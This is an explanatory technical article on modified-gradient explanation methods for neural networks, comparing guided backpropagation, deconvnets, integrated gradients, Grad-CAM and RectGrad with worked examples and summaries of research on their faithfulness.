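# What modified-gradient explanations of neural networks still explain

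## Gradients as explanations, and why people replace them

Modified-gradient explanations are methods for identifying which parts of an input a neural network's output depends on. Each method runs the network forward as usual, then sends a signal back, layer by layer, from the output to the input. The standard signal is the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input value. A modified method replaces the derivative with another rule at one or more steps and uses the resulting values at the input as an explanation. For example, guided backpropagation sets negative signals to zero, layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the inputs, and several recent methods for language models treat parts of the computation as constants.

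Many of these methods produce cleaner pictures than the gradient does, but most of the debate about them is over whether the pictures accurately reflect the network. This section starts with the gradient because people developed each method in response to something they disliked about it.

### Forward and backward through a small network

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of learned weights, usually adds a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number. The most common such function in image classifiers is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

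Explanations usually start from a class's logit rather than its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so using the logit keeps the focus on the class in question.

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units, no biases and a logit for "cat". The input is x = (2, 1).

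| Hidden unit | Weights from the input | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Weight to the cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The cat logit is 2 × 3 + 4 × 0 − 1 × 1 = 5.

Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. It starts with the weights into the cat logit, (2, 4, −1), which are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the three hidden outputs. The derivative of the ReLU is 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one. These values form the ReLU mask, here (1, 0, 1), and multiplying the weights by it elementwise leaves (2, 0, −1). Multiplying that by the transposed first weight matrix gives the true gradient with respect to the input, 2 × (1, 1) − 1 × (1, −1) = (1, 3).

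Deeper networks repeat the same two steps. With three weight matrices, the gradient is W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ W₃ᵀ u, where each D is a mask written as a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, and the vector u selects the logit to explain.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) writes the same quantity as a sum over all paths from an input to the output, a form that is often easier to think with. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the derivatives of the nonlinearities it crosses. In the example, x₂ reaches the logit through A (1 × 2 = 2) and through C (−1 × −1 = 1), for a total of 3. The path through B would contribute 4, but B is inactive, so that path contributes nothing. The paper then replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity with an arbitrary function and keeps the rest of the sum.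 Many modified backward passes fit this description.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient (1, 3) gives the effect of a tiny change in the input. For example, raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 raises the logit from 5 to 5.3. Simonyan and colleagues made a picture from the gradient, called a saliency map, which shows the size of the derivative at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest across the three colour channels). They argued by analogy with a linear model, where the weights show how much each pixel matters. Close to a given image, a deep network is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights.

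An input's contribution to the output differs from its gradient. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments whose combined value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so another dollar would return more in the second. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000.

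Gradient × input multiplies each input value by its derivative, which gives the second kind of answer, at least for a linear model. In the small network it yields (2, 3), which adds up to the logit of 5. The sum matches the logit because, while the masks stay fixed, a ReLU network without biases is just a matrix applied to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a recent survey (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), limits this summing property to linear models, which is too strict. With biases the property fails in general, because the biases contribute part of the output.

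Gradient × input implicitly compares the input with zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, gradient × input can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognizes the ball correctly. They also note that an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. Some of the map's sharpness then comes from the photograph rather than the gradient, and the same concern arises with nearly every method in this family.

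Integrated gradients, described in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), explicitly compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It averages the true gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, without changing the backward pass. The score of input i is (xᵢ − xᵢ′) times the average derivative with respect to that input. The scores sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The method requires 20 to 300 gradient computations instead of one, and someone has to choose the baseline.

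### Noise, saturation and inactive units

The most visible complaint about gradient maps is that they look like static, with bright pixels scattered over the image and only roughly concentrated on the object. Smilkov and colleagues tracked one pixel's derivatives while they changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, yet the derivatives varied widely. They concluded that a local average of the derivatives is more meaningful than the value at any single point. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore averages the maps from several dozen noisy copies of the image.

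Research on training offers one reason for the swings. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how similar a ReLU network's gradients are at two different inputs. They assumed that half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Each layer therefore halves the fraction of one input's open paths that are also open for the other, and the correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2ᴸ over L layers, to about one in 17 million at 24 layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With suitable normalization and rescaling, it falls only as 1/√L, up to a constant.

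This analysis gives only limited support to the complaint about saliency maps, because it covers networks with random weights, before any training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to lessen during training. Later work on explanation linked shattering to noisy maps. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, list shattering among the causes of unstable maps in current convolutional networks and transformers, and add that integrated gradients averages out only part of the problem. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites earlier measurements in which gradient noise grew with network depth.

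Other explanations for noisy gradients don't rely on network depth. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) treats differentiation as a filter that amplifies fine detail. For example, a ripple of height 0.01 and frequency 1,000 barely changes a function's value but adds slopes of up to 10. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) attributes the noise to irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs, and proposes removing them by thresholding the backward signal at each layer.

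How to treat the noise in a gradient map depends on what causes it. The noise may partly reflect a real dependence on scattered pixels, in which case a cleaner map is less accurate. Smilkov and colleagues left that possibility open in 2017, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise reflects learned features or a limit of the method.

Saturation is a clearer fault because a one-line function can show it. Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, even though only x could have raised the output. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying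 by the input change of 2 gives 1, the full change in output.

With two inputs, the problem can also affect methods that don't use gradients. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Both derivatives are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. The output falls only when both inputs are set to 0, so an experimenter who deletes one feature at a time would find that neither matters.

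In both functions the flat stretch comes from a ReLU that has switched off, and switched-off units cause other problems too. The mask is zero for a unit whether it is just below its threshold or far below it. Hidden unit B in the small network has the largest weight into the cat logit, but it contributes nothing to the gradient. Gradient × input credits x₁ with 2 of the 5 points. If x₁ is set to 0, unit C switches off, B switches on, and the logit becomes 2 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 6. Removing an input credited with +2 therefore raises the score by 1, because x₁ had been keeping B below zero.

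The scores also jump when an input crosses a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU with input x and a bias of −10. As x rises past 10, its gradient × input score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10 and the bias gets a score of −10, even though the output is still close to 0.

### What a backward signal is for

People put backward signals to at least three uses, and evidence for one of them often does little for the others.

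If someone reads the map as an account of what the network did with this input, the map should change when the thing it describes changes. In the small example, the gradient of a "dog" logit with weights (−1, 1, 2) is (1, −3), instead of the (1, 3) obtained from the original logit. A method that returned the same map for both classes could not explain the choice between them, however good the map looked. A map that stays the same when the learned weights change also fails to explain what the network did.

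A backward signal can also be used to predict, with little computation, how much the output will change if a pixel is deleted or a unit is set to zero. The prediction can be checked by making the change and comparing the result, as with x₁ above. Ancona and colleagues test this systematically with a measure they call Sensitivity-n. They remove random sets of n features, record how much the output changes, and correlate that with the sum of the features' scores. They also proved that none of the methods they compared, including gradient × input and integrated gradients, can match the output change exactly for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot capture interactions between features. Predictions can therefore be good for single pixels and poor for large regions, or the reverse.

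The remaining use of gradients is to search for an image that a network scores highly for a class. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and repeatedly moved it along the gradient to raise a class score, with a penalty on large pixel values, until something resembling the class appeared. A search direction can be quite wrong and still work, because any direction less than 90 degrees from the true gradient raises the score if the step is small enough.

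In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) question whether explanations should start from the gradient. They write the network as f(x) = W(x)x, where the matrix W(x) depends on the input, and send the signal back through W(x) as if it were fixed. For plain ReLU layers this gives the true gradient, so they also soften the on-off masks in the backward pass. They use the resulting signal both as a map and as a direction for changing the image, and these two uses can be confused. After ten steps towards "ostrich", photographs with no ostrich in them show recognizable necks, eyes and beaks. This is a striking result for a search, but much weaker evidence about why the network gave the original photograph its label. Satkiewicz and colleagues ran separate faithfulness tests for that.

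### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computes, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need an explanation.

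Highlighting words in a text can help users make better decisions even if the highlights contain nothing about how the model reached its answer. For example, a hypothetical system could mark random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve.

Real systems show milder versions of this. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier. Every class-specific method highlighted the lesion in the malignant case they display. They then removed image patches in order of the importance each method assigned and tracked the classifier's confidence, where a lower average means a better map. Grad-CAM, which weights internal feature maps by their gradients, scored 0.336. The closely related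 HiResCAM scored 0.417, and a random order scored 0.512.

Those figures, though, come from blocking patches inside the model's attention computation. When Poolpol and colleagues painted the patches black instead, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random order scored 0.355. The model was also modest, with 57% accuracy over three classes. A faithfulness score depends on how the tester removes parts of the input, so it is hard to interpret without that detail.

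Networks can even be trained to produce plausible gradient maps. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually went with the right label. They then trained networks with an extra penalty that pushed the gradient map onto the clothing. The share of the map falling on the clothing rose by as much as 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy when the shortcut no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with the background masked out raised that accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points. The penalized networks' maps were true gradients, computed without any modified rule, yet their plausibility improved much more than the networks' accuracy.

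Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than give up the search for faithful explanations.

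## Deconvnets and guided backpropagation

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines what units in the middle layers of an image classifier respond to. The classifier is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. First-layer filters act directly on pixels and can be viewed as small pictures, but filters in higher layers act on other feature maps, so pictures of their weights are hard to interpret. Zeiler and Fergus therefore sent a single activation backward through the layers to the pixels, using a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, a design that Zeiler and others had earlier proposed for learning features without labels.

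### From one activation to a picture

Zeiler and Fergus ran an image through the classifier, chose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero. They then passed the signal back down through the network, unpooling, rectifying and filtering it at each layer.

Unpooling reverses max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small region of a feature map. Pooling loses the position of that value, so the deconvnet stores the position during the forward pass in a variable called a switch. Suppose a 2 × 2 region has 1 and 5 in its top row and 2 and 0 in its bottom row. Pooling outputs 5, and the switch records "top right". If a backward signal of 3 reaches this region, unpooling puts the 3 in the top right position and zeros in the other three.

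Rectifying means applying ReLU to the backward signal. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that the classifier's feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of one should not be negative either. Filtering then applies the classifier's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The switches come from one photograph, so the picture resembles a small piece of that photograph. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged this and interpreted the picture as showing which structures in the photograph had excited the unit. For each feature map, they displayed the pictures for its nine strongest activations. In one case, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the pictures all showed grass in the background.

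Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve the classifier. Second-layer pictures from an earlier network had aliasing artefacts, caused by first-layer filters that moved four pixels at a time. They cut the step to two pixels and the filter width from 11 pixels to 7, and classification improved. To check the pictures, they slid a grey square over the image and found that a feature's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in its picture. This is evidence that the picture shows the right region, but a grey square is too coarse to test the edges and textures within it.

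### Three rules for one ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with ordinary backpropagation layer by layer. At a convolution, both use the flipped filters. At a max-pooling layer, the derivative is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the rest, so backpropagation sends the signal to the position that the deconvnet's switch records. Pooling switches are therefore part of the true gradient. The two methods differ only at the ReLU, where backpropagation zeroes the signal according to the sign of the forward input and the deconvnet zeroes it according to the sign of the backward signal.

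In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two rules after training a classifier with no pooling layers. Without pooling there are no switches, and the deconvnet's pictures of higher layers lost their sharp, recognizable structure. Their explanation was that a higher unit responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it. The backward pass then needs information about the particular image, which backpropagation gets from the ReLU mask. They kept both the mask and the deconvnet's rectification, and called the result guided backpropagation.

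Let z be the number that enters a ReLU in the forward pass and s the backward signal that arrives from above. Write 1[…] for a factor that equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The three rules send down:

- true gradient: s · 1[z > 0]
- deconvnet: s · 1[s > 0]
- guided backpropagation: s · 1[z > 0] · 1[s > 0]

For the cat logit of the small network from the previous section, the three rules give:

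| Hidden unit | z | s | True gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores for (x₁, x₂) | | | (1, 3) | (−2, 6) | (2, 2) |

The deconvnet sends a signal of 4 through the inactive unit B. This gives x₁ a score of −2, although a small increase in x₁ would raise the logit. Guided backpropagation blocks B but also drops C, and gives equal scores to two inputs whose true derivatives differ by a factor of three.

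Springenberg and colleagues judged their method by how its pictures looked. To compare it with the deconvnet, they replaced the larger filter steps in their trained network with 2 × 2 max pooling. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network trained with pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. They noted that neither method computes a true gradient, "but rather an imputed version".

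### Eight ways to run a network in reverse

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi separated the design choices in these methods. A backward pass can return a pooled signal to the position stored in the switch or to the centre of the region. At a ReLU, it can apply the forward mask, rectify the signal, do both or neither. The two pooling options and four ReLU options give eight architectures.

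| Reversal of pooling | Mask and rectify | Rectify only | Mask only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the stored position | guided backpropagation | deconvnet | true gradient | unnamed |
| To the centre | unnamed | unnamed | unnamed | unnamed |

Mahendran and Vedaldi call the top-left design DeSaliNet and say it is similar to the work of Springenberg and colleagues. They point out that only the true gradient has an immediate interpretation.

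They ran all eight on a picture of a trilobite, starting each time from the most active unit in the last pooling layer. The object's edges appeared only in designs that rectify the backward signal. The forward mask made the result noticeably sharper, and the switches helped slightly. The design with the mask and rectification but no switches arguably gave a crisper picture than the deconvnet, which uses switches. Their explanation for the effect of rectification is that it keeps the backward signal from being negative, as a ReLU does for activations.

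So the sharp edges come mainly from the step that departs from the gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that selecting a different unit changed the pictures little, so the edges may depend more on the photograph than on the unit.

Sharper maps did not locate objects better. Mahendran and Vedaldi fed maps from the AlexNet classifier to a segmentation program to outline the main object in each of 4,276 images. The true gradient reached an average overlap of 57.1% with the correct outline, DeSaliNet 55.6% and the deconvnet 48.3%. Using the same blob for every image scored 46.3%. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspected that the segmentation program works better with diffuse maps, because a map concentrated on the object's boundary can leave holes in the outline.

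Other researchers at the time inferred more from the sharpness. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) praised guided backpropagation for producing the sharpest pictures of the features important to a classification. They then compared guided maps from four classifiers on two images and observed that the more accurate classifiers had more sharply focused maps. This is weak evidence about what makes a classifier accurate, because the comparison used only two images and the networks also differed in architecture.

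### What the extra rectification discards

A simple example of the information these methods lose is f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) at the input (1, 1). The output is 0 because the two inputs cancel, and the gradient is (1, −1). The backward signals reaching the two ReLUs are also 1 and −1. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both set the −1 to zero and return (1, 0). A reader of that map would conclude that x₂ has no effect, although setting x₂ to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

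Sundararajan and colleagues used this weakness to construct a formal counterexample. Their axiom Sensitivity(a) requires that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Take f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), with baseline (3, 0) and input (3, 1). Changing x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, so x₂ should get a non-zero score. But the backpropagated signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is never positive, whatever the input, so both modified rules always give x₂ a score of zero.

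The true gradient violates the same axiom, but only where the function is flat at the input, as in the saturation examples. In this counterexample, the slope with respect to x₂ is −1 at the input, yet the modified rules miss it. The paper's main text attributes the failure to both methods passing signals only through active ReLUs, which is true of guided backpropagation but not of the deconvnet. The paper's appendix gives the correct explanation, which relies on the negative signal.

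Rectification can also remove evidence in favour of the output. In the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), raising x from 0.5 raises the output because it shrinks the subtracted ReLU term. The derivative there is 1, the product of two factors of −1. Both modified rules set the signal to zero after the first negative factor, so they return 0. Shrikumar and colleagues note that both rules also assign zero importance in their two-input version of this function.

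The same function can be written as x − ReLU(x − 1), using a direct connection from the input to the output. At x = 0.5, both modified rules now return 1. At x = 2, where the function is flat and the true derivative is 0, they still return 1 because they drop the negative signal that would cancel the 1 from the direct connection. The modified rules therefore give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. They lack the property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which the true gradient has.

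Negative scores can still appear in a guided backpropagation map. No ReLU lies between the lowest filters and the pixels, so a positive signal multiplied by a negative weight gives a negative score at the input. The sign of such a score is hard to interpret because the backward pass may already have discarded larger terms of either sign in higher layers.

### Explanations that do not add up

Mahendran and Vedaldi observe that in an ordinary backward pass, each layer is a linear function of the signal from above, even when the forward layer is nonlinear. The gradient of a sum of outputs is therefore the sum of their gradients. Rectifying the backward signal breaks this rule. For example, if a ReLU receives signals of 3 and −2, rectifying them separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but rectifying their sum gives 1.

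The dog logit of the small network, with weights (−1, 1, 2) from the hidden units, makes the effect visible in complete maps.

| Output explained | True gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Dog | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Cat + dog | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Cat − dog | (0, 6) | (3, 3) |

The guided maps for cat and dog add up to (4, 0), but the guided map for the sum of the two logits is (2, 0). This violates Sundararajan and colleagues' Linearity axiom, which says that the scores for a weighted sum of outputs should equal the same weighted sum of each output's scores. Doubling a single output still doubles its guided map, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

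The last row of the table matters most in practice, since people often want to know why a classifier chose one class over another. Near this input, the cat logit minus the dog logit equals 6x₂, so x₁ has no effect on the choice. There are two reasonable ways to apply guided backpropagation to this question, and they give conflicting results about whether x₁ matters. Subtracting the two guided maps gives (0, 4), which is correct for x₁ but too small for x₂. Running guided backpropagation on the difference between the logits gives (3, 3), which credits x₁ as much as x₂.

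### Guided Grad-CAM and RectGrad

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used an image of a cat and a dog to show that guided maps for the two classes look almost identical. The paper's method, also called Grad-CAM, distinguishes the classes well but produces a coarse map, with only 14 × 14 cells in the networks the paper used. It averages the true gradient of the class score over each feature map in a late layer, uses these averages as weights in a sum of the feature maps, and sets negative values in the sum to zero. To get both class sensitivity and fine detail, the paper enlarged the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided map to produce Guided Grad-CAM. People identified the class being explained 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, against 44% with guided backpropagation alone.

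Almost all of this class sensitivity comes from the Grad-CAM factor. If the guided maps for the cat and the dog are nearly the same, both contain the stripes that Selvaraju and colleagues identify as important for the "tiger cat" class. Grad-CAM removes the dog from the picture but does not show that the classifier used the stripes. Multiplication also cannot restore anything the guided map has set to zero, so the combined method still lacks the information lost by discarding negative signals, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out.

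RectGrad (Rectified Gradient), introduced by Kim and colleagues, filters more strictly. It multiplies each unit's activation a by the backward signal s that reaches it, and passes s on only if the product exceeds a threshold τ. At the input, it multiplies the signal by the pixel values and keeps the positive results. With τ = 0, this is guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. In the small network, the products for A, B and C are 6, 0 and −1, so only A passes. Kim and colleagues showed that adding a tiny positive number to every activation turns the rule into the deconvnet's, again multiplied by the input.

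They considered using the absolute value of the product, which would have kept strong evidence against the class. Their test case was a linear model in which four inputs contribute 3, 20, −100 and 0. The absolute value selects the third input, which does most to lower the chosen class's score. They wanted the map to show the units that did most to raise that score, so they deliberately left out opposing evidence.

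In practice, τ is a percentile of the products in each layer. The maps barely changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most activations are zero, so the threshold is close to zero too. Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile for most of their comparisons. They then tested the rankings by removing pixels from the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and retraining the classifier.

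| Pixel ranking | Score after removing the highest-ranked pixels | Score after removing the lowest-ranked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |
| Gradient × input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.550 | 0.427 |
| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |

Lower is better in both columns. RectGrad is clearly better at finding pixels the classifier does not need. Its lead at finding the most important pixels is tiny, and each point on the underlying curves averages only three trained networks.

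### In current software and papers

Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, offers both methods. Its guide to *attribution algorithms* describes them as gradients with a modified ReLU step that passes back only non-negative values. In Captum's source code, one function implements both methods, rectifying the signal after applying the normal ReLU derivative's mask for guided backpropagation and rectifying the incoming signal directly for the deconvnet. This agrees with the formulas above. The documentation for *Guided Backpropagation* in Xplique, another library, also correctly states that the method passes only positive gradients of positive activations.

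According to Captum's pages for *Deconvolution* and *Guided GradCAM*, the altered rule works only where the model defines its ReLUs as modules. A ReLU called as a plain function keeps its ordinary derivative. If a network called every ReLU this way, guided backpropagation would return the true gradient.

Some surveys separate the methods more carefully than others. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) compares backpropagation, the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad and, like Simonyan and colleagues, explains that they differ in how they handle the ReLU. Sarpong and Commey describe both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as keeping the forward mask and also suppressing gradients of the opposite sign. This is true of guided backpropagation, but the deconvnet ignores the forward mask, which is why it sent a signal through the inactive unit B. Their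 comparison table correctly lists both methods as lacking completeness and implementation invariance, and it also lists both as failing a test with randomized weights.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists misleading structure from modified gradients among the known problems of attribution methods. It argues that such problems have become more serious now that researchers use attributions to correct models and steer their outputs, as well as to make pictures.

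Guided backpropagation is also still used in applied work. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to a network that classifies recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to measure how relevant each part of the signal is to a class score. The paper presents suppressing negative gradients as a way to focus on features that increase the network's activation. A cardiologist checking a diagnosis would also want to see the parts of the recording that count against it, but those are the parts this rule is most likely to leave out.

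## Do these methods reconstruct the input?

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation often produce pictures that look like line drawings of the input photograph. Some researchers argue that the backward pass does little more than redraw parts of the input, and that the neuron or class under study hardly affects the result. Their evidence comes from experiments that change one part of the backward pass at a time, and from a mathematical analysis of networks with random weights.

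### Changing the neuron but keeping the masks

The result of a backward pass depends on its starting signal, which selects a neuron, and on the ReLU masks and pooling switches, which come from the input photograph. Anything recognizable in the resulting image could therefore come from either the neuron or the photograph.

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the masks and switches fixed, and changed only the starting signal. They started from the most active neuron in a layer, then a random neuron whose picture was not blank, and then a random weighted sum of all the neurons, with no negative weights in the sum. The pictures barely differed, especially for neurons in deep layers, whether they used the deconvnet, DeSaliNet (their version of guided backpropagation) or the true gradient.

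Pictures from the last pooling layer covered a smaller part of the image than pictures from the output layer. This difference comes from the architecture, because each neuron in the pooling layer is connected to only a limited region of the image. The same limited extent appeared in a backward pass with random filters and no masks or switches.

Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that researchers can learn little about individual neurons, particularly deep ones, from the pictures these methods produce. Searching for an image that excites a neuron avoids the problem, because the search starts from noise and recomputes the masks and switches at every step, so the structure in the image doesn't come from a photograph.

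They also trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from the first network's output, with the masks, the switches or both as extra input, to measure how much information about a photograph the masks and switches contain. With both, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with switches alone and 46% lower than with masks alone. These figures imply that the error was about 36% lower with switches alone than with masks alone.

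A network trained to reconstruct images can extract detail that a fixed backward rule might not. The experiment therefore shows that the masks and switches contain a lot of information about the image, but not how much of it the deconvnet uses. In the comparison of eight designs, the switches contributed less to sharp edges than the masks or the rectification did, although the trained network benefited more from the switches than from the masks.

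Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the masks and switches to the phases in a Fourier transform. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase that sets where its peaks fall. The edges of the image remain visible if the phases are kept and the amplitudes are replaced with random numbers. Masks and switches similarly record where units responded but not how strongly. Phase also records a wave's sign, since flipping the sign shifts the phase by half a cycle. Rectification in the backward pass comparably fixes the signal's sign. The analogy is loose, but it helps explain how a picture produced from a random positive signal can still have clear edges.

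The maps contain some information about what the network detected. In these experiments, the true gradient and DeSaliNet emphasized the main object in a photograph whichever class neuron they started from, while the deconvnet's response was nearly uniform. The deconvnet differs from DeSaliNet only in ignoring the ReLU masks, so the masks must contain much of the information about where the object is.

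The segmentation results fit this. The deconvnet barely beat the fixed blob on overlap and labelled fewer pixels correctly, 75.9% against 79.0%. The gradient labelled 82.8% correctly and DeSaliNet 82.3%. Only 215 of the 445 kinds of object in the test images were among the 1,000 classes the network had learned, so the maps seem to locate objects in general. That makes them useful for finding an object, but not for explaining why the network preferred one class to another.

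### Why a random network returns its input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what the three ReLU rules do in a small convolutional network with one layer of filters, a ReLU and a final layer that produces the logits. The j-th patch of the image is yⱼ and the i-th filter is wᵢ, both lists of p numbers. The hidden unit for filter i at patch j outputs ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ), and vᵢⱼ is the weight from that unit to the logit under study. All the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation c, and there are no biases.

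Guided backpropagation sends the following signal to patch j:

gⱼ = Σᵢ max(0, vᵢⱼ) · 1[wᵢ · yⱼ > 0] · wᵢ

The complete map is the sum of these signals, each placed at the position of its patch.

A unit is active when its filter points within 90 degrees of the patch, which covers half of all directions. Each active filter is the sum of a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. Gaussian filters point in every direction equally often, so the right-angle parts average to zero. The parts along the patch all point the same way as the patch, so they don't cancel. Averaged over all the filters, with inactive ones counted as zero, the result is c/√(2π) times yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖, where ‖yⱼ‖ is the length of the patch vector yⱼ. This average points in the same direction as the patch, even though the filters are random.

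The weights to the logit, once rectified to max(0, v), are never negative and average c/√(2π). They are independent of the filters, so the average of each weight-filter product is the product of the two averages. With N filters, the signal is therefore about N · c²/(2π) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖. Another logit has different random weights with the same average, so its map is about the same.

The other two rules each lack one of these non-zero averages.

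| Rule | Average weight to the logit | Average filter | Result with many filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | c/√(2π) | c/√(2π) times the patch direction | the patch direction |
| True gradient | 0 | c/√(2π) times the patch direction | noise |
| Deconvnet | c/√(2π) | 0 | noise |

Positive and negative weights cancel in the gradient, and inactive filters cancel the active ones in the deconvnet. Both cancellations leave only random variation, which grows as √N, while the patch in the guided map grows as N.

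*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) illustrates the geometry with eight filters in a plane. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and the filters have length 1 and are 45 degrees apart, starting at 22.5 degrees. The four filters at ±22.5 and ±67.5 degrees are active. Let the cat logit have weight 1 for the filters at 22.5 and −67.5 degrees and −1 for the other two active filters, and let the dog logit have the opposite weights.

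| Output explained | True gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, −1.08) | (1.31, −0.54) |
| Dog | (0, 1.08) | (1.31, 0.54) |

The two gradients point in opposite directions, both at right angles to the input. Both guided maps lie within 22.5 degrees of the input, even though the two logits have opposite weights. With thousands of random filters, the angle between each guided map and the input shrinks towards zero.

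### Assumptions behind the theorem

Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same length ‖yⱼ‖, and they ignore the pixels at the image's border, which belong to fewer patches. Under those conditions, the overlapping patches add up to a scaled copy of the image, so they conclude that the guided map approximates the whole image.

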